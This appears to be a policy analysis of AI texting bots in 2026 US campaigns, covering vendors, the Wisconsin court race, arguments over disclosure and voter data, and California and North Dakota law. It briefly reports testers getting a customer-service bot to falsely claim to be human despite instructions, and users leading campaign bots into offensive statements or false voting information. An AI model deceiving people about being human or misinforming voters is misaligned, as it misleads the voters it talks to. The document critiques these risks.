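Supporters disagree about how much it matters that voters know they are talking to software. Carroll told Deseret News that personalised outreach will be necessary, but will work only if campaigns are open about using AI in place of volunteers. Missey gave Campaigns & Elections a practical reason for disclosure. He said some recipients are reluctant to talk to an AI, but others reply more readily and have longer, more meaningful conversations when they know. He called this evidence anecdotal, but it is plausible, since people might ask a machine basic questions they would be embarrassed to ask a volunteer.

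Convos has relatively little to lose by being open about its use of AI, because its virtual assistant never claims to be the candidate. Still, the company only encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the starter text. Leaving that choice to clients is odd if openness is essential to the method.

aKillion and Subtext, which sell a candidate persona, emphasise speed and the candidate's voice. In their launch statement, Sheeks said that candidates could "connect authentically with every community they represent". Mike Donoghue, Subtext's chief executive, called real-time, two-way communication "the only way to build genuine trust between a candidate and a voter". The statement does not mention telling voters that an AI is writing.

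One reasonable argument for the first person is that someone who asks what Ruiz thinks about hospital funding wants to hear it from Ruiz. "I voted for it because my mother was a nurse" is also more informative about her than "Senator Ruiz supported the measure". But Donoghue's claim is about trust between two people, and the candidate may never see the conversation. The trust rests on a mistake if the voter believes that Ruiz is typing. A voter who knows that an AI is typing can judge whether the answers match what Ruiz has said and done, which is a better basis for trust.

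Dean's chatbot shows that a campaign can give a bot a persona and still label it as AI, so the two camps do not have to disagree. They conflict only if the label drives voters away or if the persona's appeal depends on voters not knowing it is AI.

Political consultants seem to think disclosure matters a great deal. In the AAPC survey, they judged an ad with an AI-made recording of a candidate reading a quotation that he or she had given only in print. When the ad disclosed the AI, 48 per cent called this ethical and 40 per cent unethical. Without disclosure, 14 per cent called it ethical and 76 per cent unethical. A realistic voice may bother people more than a text does, but the recording is milder in another respect, because the words were the candidate's own.

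### Republicans and Democrats

The same survey is the best evidence on which party's professionals have taken up AI faster:

| AAPC members | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily for work, 2025 | 28% | 44% |
| Used AI daily for work, 2026 | 49% | 64% |
| Used custom-built political AI, 2026 | 3% | 14% |
| Expected AI's effect on campaigns to be positive, 2026 | 27% | 59% |

The 15-point gap in daily use between the parties in 2026 is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. With about 96 consultants from each party, the threshold is around 14 points. The 16-point gap a year earlier makes a real difference more plausible. Democrats were roughly a year behind, since their 2026 figure was slightly above the Republicans' 2025 figure.

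Santalucia told Javaid that Democratic campaigns hesitate over new technology while Republican ones are eager to experiment. Wilson said Democrats are more troubled by AI's environmental footprint and its threat to jobs and unions. "We just don't have that on the right," he said. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reported that many Democratic operatives were wary of the privacy risks and worried about their own jobs. Larry Huynh, a Democratic strategist, told the outlet that many Democrats use AI but that he did not see the same scepticism among Republicans.

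Axios also reported that the Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude. The committee allowed Gemini, which an official said worked well with its existing tools, so the ban looks more like a choice of supplier than hostility to AI. In the AAPC survey, Democratic consultants were more likely than Republican ones to use both of the barred products.

None of these figures measures the use of texting bots. The survey covered consultants' own work, so someone who uses ChatGPT every day to summarise news articles counts as a daily user. The closest category is custom-built political AI, where the Republican lead is about 13 people to 3.

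The campaigns and groups that reporters have named show nearly the reverse pattern. Parsi is a Democrat, Defend Our Courts is aligned with the party, and Shamaine Daniels was using an AI phone caller in 2023. In spring 2026, a Republican operative told Axios about AI agents that would phone voters and try to persuade them, and Axios listed the idea as "on the horizon". These few cases are not a fair sample, especially since most clients prefer to stay anonymous, but they are a reason not to assume that the party whose consultants use AI more in their office work also has more bots texting voters.

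## The case against them

Two of the best-known critics of campaign texting bots, Josh Justice of Peerly and Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, sell texting services run by people. Scale to Win advertises a price of 1.5 cents per outgoing text segment, so it loses income when a client moves its texting to a bot company. Both men therefore have a motive to object, but that doesn't settle whether bots mislead voters. Two critics with less at stake are Dietram Scheufele, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Jessica Alter, who chairs the nonprofit Tech for Campaigns.

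### What a private conversation is worth

Justice told Javaid that he does not think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He wants campaigns to reveal immediately that a persuasive bot is writing. He said a disclaimer would make the practice "a lot better", but it "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing".

He did not explain that purpose, but the history of peer-to-peer texting suggests what he meant. Suppose a volunteer for Ellen Ruiz, the invented state senator, texts with the nurse who asked about hospital funding. Besides facts she could have found elsewhere, the nurse gets a little of another person's attention. The volunteer gave up part of an evening to text her, which is evidence that somebody thinks Ruiz is worth the trouble. The volunteer may also remember what the nurse wrote about her ward and mention it at the office.

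Unlike a volunteer, a bot doesn't give up an evening to text a voter. If the nurse thinks she is texting a person, she gives her time and candour in return for human attention that she isn't getting. If she knows it is a bot, she isn't misled, but the conversation lacks the human attention that made it better than a leaflet. Ben Haynes, a political consultant, expressed a similar feeling when he told Deseret News that campaigns "should always be about people".

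The first half of this argument is sound, and it is strongest against bots that pose as the candidate without an AI label. A voter who thinks Ruiz herself is typing overestimates the attention they are getting far more than a voter who mistakes an AI assistant for a volunteer.

The second half shows that talking to a labelled bot is worth less than talking to a volunteer, but not that the bot is unethical. Reading a leaflet is also worth less, and nobody thinks leaflets are wrong. Many voters don't want attention anyway, and someone who needs to know how Ruiz voted may be glad not to have to make conversation with a stranger. In an early Tech Policy Press article, Nathan Sanders suggested that a campaign chatbot could help people who want information, especially in local races. In the same article Winters, of the privacy group EPIC, rejected using chatbots for highly personalised outreach.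 The two positions are compatible, because Sanders was thinking of voters who come with a question and Winters of voters a campaign has picked out to persuade. The Wisconsin bot did some of both, since it answered questions from people Defend Our Courts had selected as undecided.

A comment by Justice himself counts against his argument. In Campaigns & Elections' *Revolutionizing Political Messaging*, a promotional article for Peerly, he said of peer-to-peer texting that his company had "loved the idea of this two-way dialog" but found that "it just wasn't happening". If that was typical, bots are mostly holding conversations that would not otherwise have happened, and the nurse would not have heard from a volunteer anyway.

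The article was advertising AMP AI, Peerly's own software, which sorts replies and gives campaigns "on-brand responses". *Mobile-First Political Strategy Featuring 4K Video Drives Higher Voter Engagement* (Jagoda, 2026) describes an April 2026 podcast on which Justice also discussed using AI to process replies and analyse their sentiment. He told Javaid that AI is acceptable for analysing data and guiding volunteers, so he seems to accept software that reads messages and helps with the answers, as long as a person conducts the conversation.

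That line is coherent, but it offers less protection than it seems to. A volunteer who approves a suggested reply every ten seconds is paying very little attention to the people receiving them. Still, someone who reads each message before sending it can notice a serious mistake.

### False answers and promises

Rifkin thinks the risks of using generative AI outweigh the benefits. He told Javaid that a chatbot may give false information and that people can lead one to say "some pretty horrific things", which is worse if it writes in the candidate's voice.

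A starter text that goes to 100,000 phones will reach some people who support the other side. Any of them can spend an evening leading Ruiz's bot into an insult and then post a screenshot. That screenshot can reach the whole district, while a good reply pleases only the voter who receives it. Suppose the bot writes 50,000 replies and only one in 10,000 is disgraceful. Human volunteers might do worse, but Ruiz would still have five disgraceful replies to explain.

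A bot can also do damage while being polite. Two days after the election, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026), which warned that voters risk receiving promises the campaign may not endorse. Suppose a voter asks whether Ruiz would ever support closing the county hospital. If an assistant misreports her position by writing "Senator Ruiz never will," her staff can correct the report. But if a persona writes "I never will," Ruiz appears to have given her word, and a correction makes her look like she is breaking a promise.

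Tom Carroll of Convos responded to this kind of objection in Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms* and conceded much of it. He wrote that a campaign can disown a fake ad, but a wrong answer about where to vote is much harder to detect. He argued that campaigns should take responsibility for every message sent in their name. He said their bots should use approved material and verified public information, and should not invent policy positions or take answers from the open internet. They should also keep records for staff to review and pass sensitive or unexpected questions to a person.

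These rules would remove much of the risk, and the records are an advantage over older methods such as doorstep canvassing, where volunteers have presumably always made unauthorised promises that nobody recorded.

But a transcript is useful only if somebody reads it, and a campaign that bought Subtext's persona to avoid manual oversight is unlikely to check for errors.

Carroll's principle is also incomplete when the client is not the candidate. After the Wisconsin race, a spokesperson for Chris Taylor, the judge the bot supported, told Wisconsin Public Radio that her campaign "can't control the activity of outside groups". Defend Our Courts could take responsibility for what its bot wrote about Taylor's record, but a voter who disliked an answer might well have blamed her.

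Rifkin does not separate his two risks, although they fall on different people. A candidate who buys a persona chooses to risk embarrassment and may reasonably decide the risk is worth taking, but a voter who gets a false answer made no such choice. The risk of false answers, though duller, is therefore the better argument for restraint, and it applies to assistants as well as personas.

### Misinformation at scale

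Scheufele, who studies how new technologies change communication, called the use of chatbots with voters a "slippery slope". He told Wisconsin Public Radio that people could always spread misinformation, but that before AI it was very difficult to do so at scale and in a way that "almost responds in real time to events".

Rifkin worries about a bot that makes errors its owner doesn't want. Scheufele's warning also covers a bot that does what its owner wants. Suppose a false rumour about Ruiz's opponent starts on the Saturday before the election. A group that supports her could add a paragraph to its bot's documents, and within minutes the bot could raise the rumour in every conversation and answer each voter's doubts about it. The opponent could see and answer the same claim in a television ad, but he may not find out about private texts until after the vote.

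The rumour could persuade people even if it were false. AEI, a Washington think tank, has summarised research in which chatbots persuaded people by making many factual claims, accurate or not.

Election and civil-rights groups were more concerned about false information on how to vote. In June 2026, 24 of them, including Common Cause and the NAACP, signed Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026). They wanted chatbots to stop answering questions about the time, place and manner of voting and send people to election offices or trusted nonpartisan sources instead. One reason they gave was that widespread redistricting had left voters confused about where and how to vote. Six days later, Subtext cited redistricting and relocated polling sites as reasons for campaigns to buy its persona.

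Both were responding to a real need, but the groups had the safer answer. Following a link to the county election office takes a voter a minute, while being given last year's polling place may keep her from voting. According to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, general-purpose chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong on the eve of the election.

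The groups also wanted the restrictions to cover any question about elections or candidates, with warnings about accuracy as a minimum. A campaign texting bot that followed the full restrictions couldn't answer questions about the election or its own candidate. But the groups were writing to technology companies about chatbots in general and may not have had campaigns' own bots in mind.

Simon and Altay (2025) make a good scholarly case against alarm in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that people had overestimated generative AI's influence on the results. The large effects many had predicted did not appear, and traditional sources of influence mattered more. Their review is a reason to discount dramatic forecasts in general, but it is weaker evidence about texting bots, because so few campaigns had tried anything like them by 2024.

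The Wisconsin figures are a more direct check on Scheufele's warning. About 1 per cent of the people who got the bot's text replied. Everyone else got an ordinary mass text of the kind campaigns were already sending in 2020. Only the people who replied could have received misinformation that adapted to them, and there is no report that any did. The software could do what he describes, but there is little sign so far of anyone using it that way on the scale he fears.

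The slippery slope argument is a prediction, though, and little besides the restraint of campaigns and vendors would keep it from coming true. Democratic party bodies tried to agree on rules for using AI in 2024, but the effort "went nowhere", Florida Politics reported that June.

Outside groups mostly focused on other AI issues. In August 2024, the Brennan Center called for laws requiring campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to engage voters, and complained that state bills dealt almost exclusively with deepfakes. Two years later, the center's Lawrence Norden discussed a new brief on AI and election disinformation in general in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Bayar's article on campaign chatbots came out after the polls had closed. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites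 scholars who see the same imbalance in the press, which covers deepfakes at the expense of AI's more routine uses.

### A channel people already hate

Alter doubts the bots are worth the effort. She told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI is not at its best when used to "rescue channels that people already hate". She would rather use it to find new and measurable ways to reach people. She acknowledged that texts can still raise turnout and that AI might help.

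The economics of texting make her case stronger than she did. A text costs the sender a cent or two, but it makes the recipient a little less willing to read the next one, whoever sends it. Each campaign therefore sends more texts than is good for campaigns as a whole. A bot that gets more out of every reply makes it worthwhile to send even more. In Wisconsin, about one in 110 people who received a text answered it. The others just got one more political text, however good the conversations were. At Scale to Win's advertised rate, 110 short texts would cost $1.65. That is a very low price for a conversation with an undecided voter, so other groups have a strong reason to copy the method.

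AI isn't popular either. In a New York Times/Siena poll from May 2026, reported by FiftyPlusOne, 16 per cent of registered voters called AI mostly good and 35 per cent called it mostly bad. Among Democrats, 42 per cent said mostly bad. The largest group, 45 per cent of voters, chose neither, so the poll doesn't show that most people would object to a bot. But campaigns seem nervous. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that his clients avoid publicity partly because it is "very muddy" how the public will see the tool.

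The vendors can reply that people hate the content of campaign texts rather than texting itself. AEI points out that campaign texts usually try to provoke fear or anger and then ask for something, while the chatbots in the research it summarised were most persuasive when they were calm and stuck to evidence. A voter who is sick of countdown clocks and invented emergencies might welcome a sender that answers questions. Texts can also reach 97 per cent of Americans, according to Carroll. Justice, who disagrees with him on most other points, told Javaid that texts don't have to compete with a social media algorithm.

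This reply has some merit, but recipients have to read and answer the starter text before they find out that this sender is different, and people have learned not to after years of bad texts. Alter's advice is probably right for the profession as a whole, but a single campaign would find it hard to follow three weeks before an election, when it has a list of phone numbers and no new channel for reaching voters.

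Stefanie Party, the Cleveland voter, had a different complaint, telling Javaid, "You really can't tell who they're coming from." Even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information, she said, she would have "no idea who's on the other side of that". Telling her that a bot is writing would not solve this, because she still would not know who was running it.

It was already hard to tell who had sent a political text before campaigns used bots. Fortune (2024) quoted texts in the names of Donald Trump, Nancy Pelosi and James Carville, and warned that some of the many groups asking for money were not legitimate. A bot can make the sender harder to identify, because it can keep up a friendly conversation without ever making clear who is behind it.

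In *My First Encounter With a Political Spambot*, Tom Bedor, a software engineering leader in California, described an exchange of this kind, though the texts came from an advocacy operation rather than a candidate. "Emma" wrote to him about American and Israeli efforts to reach peace with Iran. She claimed to be with a group called Friends for Peace but linked to the website of another organisation, Allyvia. According to a notice on the site, a company called Clock Tower X was distributing the material on behalf of the State of Israel. Bedor then learned from a registration statement that Brad Parscale, once Trump's campaign manager, controlled the company.

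Bedor could not prove that Emma was a bot. He declared his love to Emma, then posed as a confused grandparent, and took the repetitive, credulous answers as strong evidence. When he asked directly whether Emma was an LLM, he got no answer. Tracing one sender took a software engineer and a federal filing. Party was getting as many as five texts a day.

In principle, a bot could disclose who is paying for the messages better than a mass text does. When a voter asks, an open campaign's bot can reply within seconds with the campaign's legal name and a link. But the voter would still need to check the answer elsewhere, since a dishonest sender could just as easily have its bot give a false name.

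## What voters were told

The clearest record of how a campaign texting bot introduced itself comes from the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. Defend Our Courts, an outside group, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million people in support of Chris Taylor, a former Democratic legislator. One message, shared with Wisconsin Public Radio, asked whether the voter had any questions about Taylor's record "and why it matters", then continued, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". The voter could reply with questions until Tuesday's election.

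Over 10,000 people, about 1 per cent of recipients, exchanged messages with the bot. For everyone else, the group's own texts were the only chance to learn from the sender who or what was writing.

### The group behind the assistant

Defend Our Courts had taken sides in a court election before. In 2025 it raised $5 million to support three "Democratic-aligned" justices in Pennsylvania, all of whom won. In Wisconsin it texted voters it had identified as undecided. Joe Bachman, a cofounder of the group and managing partner of Polaris Strategy Group, told Wisconsin Public Radio that he had the idea less than two months before the election, when most residents still did not know whom to vote for. He wanted to invite voters to a conversation and "to educate them". The group and Convos said the bot was meant to help voters "make an informed decision".

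These descriptions may be sincere, but they are incomplete. The training material that Deseret News listed covered Taylor and the election but not her opponent. The newspaper also described Convos's business more bluntly than Bachman did, saying it sends mass texts in the hope of starting conversations "that win voters' support". A group that only wanted to educate people would have had little reason to target undecided voters.

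Taylor won easily. Her campaign's spokesperson pointed out that the campaign could not control outside groups and said that voters should "independently examine" the candidates. Voters who texted the assistant a list of questions may have thought they were doing that.

### What "virtual assistant" conveys

A voter who gets a text like this might want to know that an AI is writing, that the candidate is not, that the sender will keep her replies, that the purpose is to win her vote, and who is paying. The phrase "virtual assistant" conveys roughly the first two.

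Voters could mistake a bot with a candidate persona for the candidate, but the phrase "virtual assistant" rules this out because no judge would call herself that.

The phrase "virtual assistant" mostly conveys that an AI is writing. People use it for products like Siri and Alexa, and most recipients probably pictured software. But it is also a job title for people who work from home answering email and booking travel for clients. Voters who think of software may still picture a bank's old chatbot, which picks from stored answers, rather than a model that composes new answers and can get them wrong. Adding the word "AI" would make clear that the assistant is not a person and make voters less likely to picture the older kind of chatbot. The words quoted from the Wisconsin text come close to the disclosure that Convos encourages its clients to make, according to Campaigns & Elections, but do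 not fully make it.

Bachman may have known of a clearer way to tell voters they were talking to an AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted a Joe Bachman as spokesperson for Shamaine Daniels, whose AI phone caller, Ashley, told people outright that it was an AI. He is probably the same man, since Defend Our Courts had also been active in Pennsylvania, but neither report makes the connection.

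The phrase does not identify who is paying, and it may mislead. A voter who gets a text about Chris Taylor from an assistant would naturally guess that the assistant is Taylor's. The quoted words name her but not Defend Our Courts, although the full message may have included a line about who paid for it. Such lines are common in ordinary campaign texts. A sample from EZ Texting, which sells texting software, ends with "Paid for by", the committee's name and opt-out instructions. The name "Defend Our Courts" would not have revealed much by itself, since a group on either side could have chosen it, but a voter could have looked it up.

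The phrase also doesn't suggest that anyone will keep the replies, whereas Ashley told people that it was recording the call. According to Tech Talks Daily, Convos analyses replies for sentiment and "alignment", which presumably means how close the voter is to the client's side. Tom Carroll, its chief executive, told Deseret News that campaigns get detailed information on voters' most common questions, concerns and frustrations. Subtext goes further and adds every exchange with its persona, IONCandidate, to the voter's file. Many people would be surprised to learn that a campaign was analysing their messages.

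Andrew Missey of Convos says that some people have more meaningful conversations when they know they are texting an AI. If he is right, telling voters about the AI makes it more important whether their messages are stored. Suppose a voter is behind on her mortgage and would be embarrassed to tell a volunteer, so she tells the bot for Ellen Ruiz, the invented state senator. If a staff member can read the message the next morning, the voter was wrong to assume that no person would see it, and the label "AI" helped to mislead her. A campaign that tells voters they are texting an AI therefore has more reason to tell them that it stores their messages.

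The word "assistant" is misleading about the purpose of the conversation, because an assistant normally works for the person it is assisting. Anybody who gets a text from Ruiz for Congress a few days before an election can guess what it is for. The purpose was probably less obvious in Wisconsin, where judicial elections are officially nonpartisan and the text offered to answer questions. The recipients there also seemed undecided, and some were presumably looking for neutral information.

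CBS News reported that the AI agents used in the midterms record what voters care about and "in some cases" try to change their minds. A voter who is told only that she is texting an assistant can't tell whether it is trying to change hers.

A voter might also wonder why she got the text. The Wisconsin texts went to people on a list of undecided voters. Kloiber, the Kentucky Democrat whose app wrote letters to voters, and his friend Tom Szczygielski used software "to essentially Google voters", as Government Technology put it, and gave the app an anonymised version of the results. They hoped to sell the app to other Democratic campaigns. Few campaigns would want to explain in a first text how they chose the recipient, and that is probably too much to ask, but a bot could answer honestly if a voter asked.

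### Fitting it into a text

Campaigns might object that a text message is too short for all this. A standard text holds 160 characters, and Ruiz's staff could cover all five points in 158:

"I'm an AI, not Ellen Ruiz, and I'm here to win her your vote. Her campaign keeps your replies. What matters to you? Paid for by Ruiz for Congress. STOP to end"

No consultant would write this message voluntarily, and it would probably put some people off. But that is an objection to telling voters these things at all, and is unrelated to the length of a text.

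The Wisconsin text may have had room to add "AI" and the name of the group at no extra cost. The words that Wisconsin Public Radio quoted come to about 180 characters. Phone networks split texts over 160 characters into segments of 153, so the message already needed two segments and had more than 100 characters unused, unless other lines filled them. Where disclosure does require another segment, the added cost is modest. At the 1.5 cents per segment that Scale to Win advertises, an extra segment for 1.1 million people would cost $16,500.

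### When voters find out

A campaign can disclose its use of AI in the starter text, in the bot's first reply, or only when a voter asks. Convos recommends the starter text, and Javaid reported that North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose it in the first message.

The argument for labeling the bot in the starter text is that a voter can decide whether to talk to it before she has said anything. EZ Texting's sample text includes the line "Questions? Reply here." and its software sends the replies to a team inbox, where a person can answer them. A campaign could use the same words and send the replies to an LLM. Without a label, the voter can't know whether she is writing to a person or an LLM.

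A label in the bot's first reply comes too late for anything the voter wrote in her first message. An honest campaign could easily make this mistake. When a staff member writes the first text and the AI only handles the replies, the staff member could reasonably think the first text needs no AI label. But that text is meant to start a conversation with the bot, so the label belongs there.

When a bot discloses only on request, voters must already be suspicious enough to ask. Disclosure also depends on how the bot answers the question "Is this really you?" An honest answer is consistent with a virtual assistant's earlier messages but contradicts the premise of a conversation with a persona, and a model told to write as Ruiz may need a separate instruction to disclose that it is not her. Neither Subtext's announcement nor Javaid's article indicates how a persona would reply.

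Voters can forget even a label in the starter text. Someone who got Ruiz's first message in June and returns in October will see the label only if she scrolls up. If the bot uses a persona, she will also have read "I" and "my" in every message since. The software already tracks the conversation, so it could easily repeat the label when a voter returns after a few weeks.

Voters may also mistake a person for the bot, since IONCandidate hands its more sensitive conversations to a person. A voter who shares something private, believing she is talking to a machine, might prompt the software to pass her conversation on. Subtext's announcement does not mention telling voters when a person takes over.

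### How the vendors compare

The vendors and their clients have made very different amounts of information public:

| Bot | Form | What is public about disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Convos, general advice | Virtual assistant | Encourages clients to disclose the AI in the starter text, but leaves the choice to them |
| Convos, Wisconsin | Virtual assistant | "I'm a virtual assistant"; the quoted words include neither "AI" nor the group's name |
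| IONCandidate | Candidate persona | The launch announcement does not mention it |
| Vector Political | Not specified | Javaid's article has totals but no sample of the wording |
| Dean Machine | Candidate persona on a website | The campaign labelled it as an AI tool and not the candidate |

Convos leaves disclosure to its clients, and the Wisconsin client's text was decent but a little vague. Missey told Campaigns & Elections that his company was "not trying to deceive people" and that the industry needed a standard for ethical and transparent use. Convos could supply part of that standard by putting "I'm an AI" in every starter text by default. Clients now have to remember to add it themselves. With the default, a client who wanted to remove it would have to ask, and would probably have to give a reason.

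The missing information about IONCandidate matters more, because a persona needs a label more than an assistant does. Subtext wrote its announcement for campaigns and agencies, not for voters, so the omission doesn't prove that clients leave the AI undisclosed, and any of them could add a label. But the announcement is long enough to include a table of performance figures, and a campaign in California would want to know whether the product handled disclosure. Most likely, the two companies did not think disclosure would help them sell a persona as "authentic dialogue at scale", since it would remind people that the candidate was absent.

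Clark Dean clearly labeled his persona, but he had less to lose by doing so. People who open a chat window on a candidate's website already expect software, while people who get a text in a candidate's name may not.

### Why clients avoid publicity

Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that his clients were reluctant to go public because of uncertainty about public opinion and because candidates don't want to share their "secret sauce".

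The "secret sauce" explanation is rather weak. The vendors advertise their products, and any rival campaign can book a demonstration on IONCandidate's website. A campaign might want to protect its instructions to the bot or its list of targets, but it could admit to using a bot without revealing either.

Fear of the public's reaction is more plausible, and some evidence from outside the industry supports it. PolitiFact cited a November 2025 study that found campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the media and the public to respond badly. By June 2026 the site saw signs that this was changing. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery was "a really normalizing force".

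She was talking about images, and the change may not extend to private conversations. Absurd AI videos of politicians usually don't fool the voters who see them, but a voter who spends twenty minutes telling Ruiz about her mother's care home and then discovers that Ruiz was never there has a much more personal reason to be angry.

This fear is hard to reconcile with the vendors' assurances about openness. A campaign that clearly labels its bot in 100,000 starter texts has already made its use of the bot public, since any recipient can forward a text to a reporter, as somebody did in Wisconsin. So a client who wants to keep the bot out of the news has a reason to avoid a clear label. The clients' silence is therefore some evidence that not all of them labelled their bots clearly.

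A lack of publicity about a bot is not strong evidence that a campaign hid it from voters. A candidate may be willing to tell voters about a bot but not want to be the subject of a news story about AI. Most people also ignore campaign texts, so even a well-labelled bot could go unnoticed for months.

The publicly known cases probably make campaigns' use of texting bots look more open than it was, because reporters can describe only the cases they hear about. Defend Our Courts talked to a reporter about a bot that had introduced itself as an assistant, and Dean issued a press release about one that he had labelled. A campaign whose persona never mentioned AI would have had good reason to decline an interview.

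The timing of this publicity also limited its value to voters. Wisconsin Public Radio's report appeared on 15 April, eight days after the election. Ace Parsi, the West Virginia Democrat, discussed his bots in a CBS News article published four days before the polls closed. He deserves credit for talking about a decision that could have embarrassed him. But an interview with a national broadcaster is no substitute for a label in the text, because many of the people who got his campaign's messages will not have read it.

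### Checking private messages

Outsiders can check what campaigns disclose about AI-made videos by watching them. Deseret News reported that a Ken Paxton ad showing his Senate primary opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat had a small-print AI label even though it was obviously fabricated. Cornyn responded in March with his own AI video, which had no label. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* noted that Pratt, a candidate in California, had made AI campaign videos without labelling them.

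Texts are harder to check because each one goes to a private phone. Nobody appears to have published a systematic collection of messages from campaign texting bots, so there is no reliable estimate of how many disclosed the AI, and little is known about how they worded it. The Wisconsin wording comes from one group in one race and may not be typical even of Convos's clients.

An audit would not be very difficult. Researchers could recruit a few thousand registered voters in competitive districts and ask them to forward every political text they received. They could then ask each sender whether a person is writing, who is paying, and what happens to the answers. This would miss campaigns that text only small, carefully chosen lists, but it would catch the large programmes. It would also separate assistants from personas, which the vendors' published totals do not.

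The vendors could more easily publish their starter texts, which go out before the voter has written anything. Publishing whole conversations would expose what voters had written, but a company could remove recipients' names and post every starter text it had sent in 2026 without revealing any voter's views.

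## What laws and company rules required

Neither North Dakota nor California law requires campaigns to tell recipients in their first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, although Javaid reported in July 2026 that campaigns in both states had to do so. California's bot law applies only to deliberate deception, sets no time for disclosure and probably does not cover ordinary text messages. North Dakota's law on AI in political messages covers faces and audible voices and exempts software that only writes text. A campaign that texted voters in either state through an unlabelled candidate persona would have had a good legal defence.

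### California's bot law

California passed SB 1001, its law on undisclosed bots, in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. The law took effect in July 2019. *I Am Robot* (2019), a note to businesses from the law firm Perkins Coie, called it the first regulation of its kind in the country.

The main provision, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's "artificial identity". The ban applies only when the purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

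Whether California's bot law covers text messages depends on how it defines "bot" and "online." *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account that runs with little or no human involvement, and "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. If Ellen Ruiz, the invented state senator, were running in California, a chat window on her website would plainly qualify. A text message goes over the phone network to one private phone, and a phone number isn't obviously an online account. A prosecutor could argue that the phone's messaging app is a digital application, but would still have trouble showing that it is public-facing. A National Law Review article illustrated the law with a Twitter or Facebook account that urges Californians to vote for someone, the sort of bot people worried about in 2018.

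The rule on intent is a bigger obstacle than it looks because it requires intent to deceive voters about both who is writing and what the message says. If Ruiz's persona never mentions AI and accurately tells a voter, "I voted for the school funding bill," her campaign may well have meant the voter to think a person was writing. But because the claim about the vote is true, the campaign may not have deceived the voter about the content of the message. One could reasonably argue that "I" is part of the content and that Ruiz wasn't the one typing, but a campaign's lawyer could easily argue that the legislature must have meant something more.

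A bot that introduces itself as a virtual assistant is safer still. The disclosure has to be "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed" to inform people that they are dealing with a bot, and the phrase "virtual assistant" probably meets that standard. The section does not say the disclosure must appear in the first message. A campaign could defend a notice in the bot's first reply as reasonably designed, but it would struggle to defend one that came at the end of a long conversation.

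The section doesn't set a penalty either. Prosecutors could try California's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That law is about business practices, so it applies more clearly to a vendor that sells texting bots than to a candidate for Congress.

### The amendment that failed

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have changed most of this. It would have dropped the intent test and required a bot to disclose that it was not human when it "first communicates" with a person. The attorney general or local prosecutors could have sought a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation in court. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back on 29 August. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) still lists the 2018 act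 as the only source of section 17941.

AB 410 closely resembles the rule Javaid described, so it may be the source of the mistake. Someone who knew that California had a bot law and had seen the text of the bill could easily have confused the two.

The bill would also have required bots to answer truthfully about whether they were human, including when a voter asked a persona "Is this really you?" An analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), describes a mock call from a dermatology office by a Bland AI customer-service bot. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but testers easily got it to claim that it was human. The committee noted that disclosing this in an introduction is much simpler, since the software can send it before the person has typed anything.

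Even AB 410 might not have covered some texting bots. It applied only to bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, so it probably would not have covered a clearly labelled assistant. Its author also agreed to limit it to bots that operate autonomously, which would probably have exempted a service in which volunteers read and approve AI-written replies, even if they approved them quickly. And because the bill still defined a bot as an "online account or application", it would have remained somewhat unclear whether it covered text messages.

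Legislators have a constitutional reason to write these laws narrowly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the committee that requiring all chatbots to identify themselves, not just deceptive ones, would violate the First Amendment. The committee thought this debatable. It cited a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system acts more autonomously, because its output is less clearly any human's speech. The committee also pointed out that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements, which leave speakers free to say what they like.

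But the committee conceded that some bots might be "so closely calibrated to a human's message" that the bill would affect that human's freedom of speech. A campaign texting bot is a strong example, because staff choose its documents, write its instructions and set its goals. It also talks about an election, and courts protect election speech most strongly. A short, factual label would probably survive a legal challenge anyway, for much the same reason that "Paid for by" lines do. The free-speech objection is stronger against rules that go beyond a label.

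### North Dakota's exemption for text

North Dakota's law seems at first to cover texting bots. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) applies to any action anyone takes for a political purpose, and it lists text among the kinds of content that may need a label. The duty to label doesn't depend on intent or on how close the election is. The label must be prominent and read "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE".

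However, the label is required only when someone has used AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human", which a text message doesn't do. The next subsection also exempts content that uses AI only to generate text, as long as it doesn't create a new impersonation of a person's "likeness or voice".

The statute pairs "voice" with "audibly" and so plainly means sound, which means Subtext's phrase "in the candidate's voice" does not bring a persona under the law. The argument that the law applies would work if Ruiz's bot sent a cloned voice message or an AI-made picture of her, but it fails for written replies. A virtual assistant is even further from being covered.

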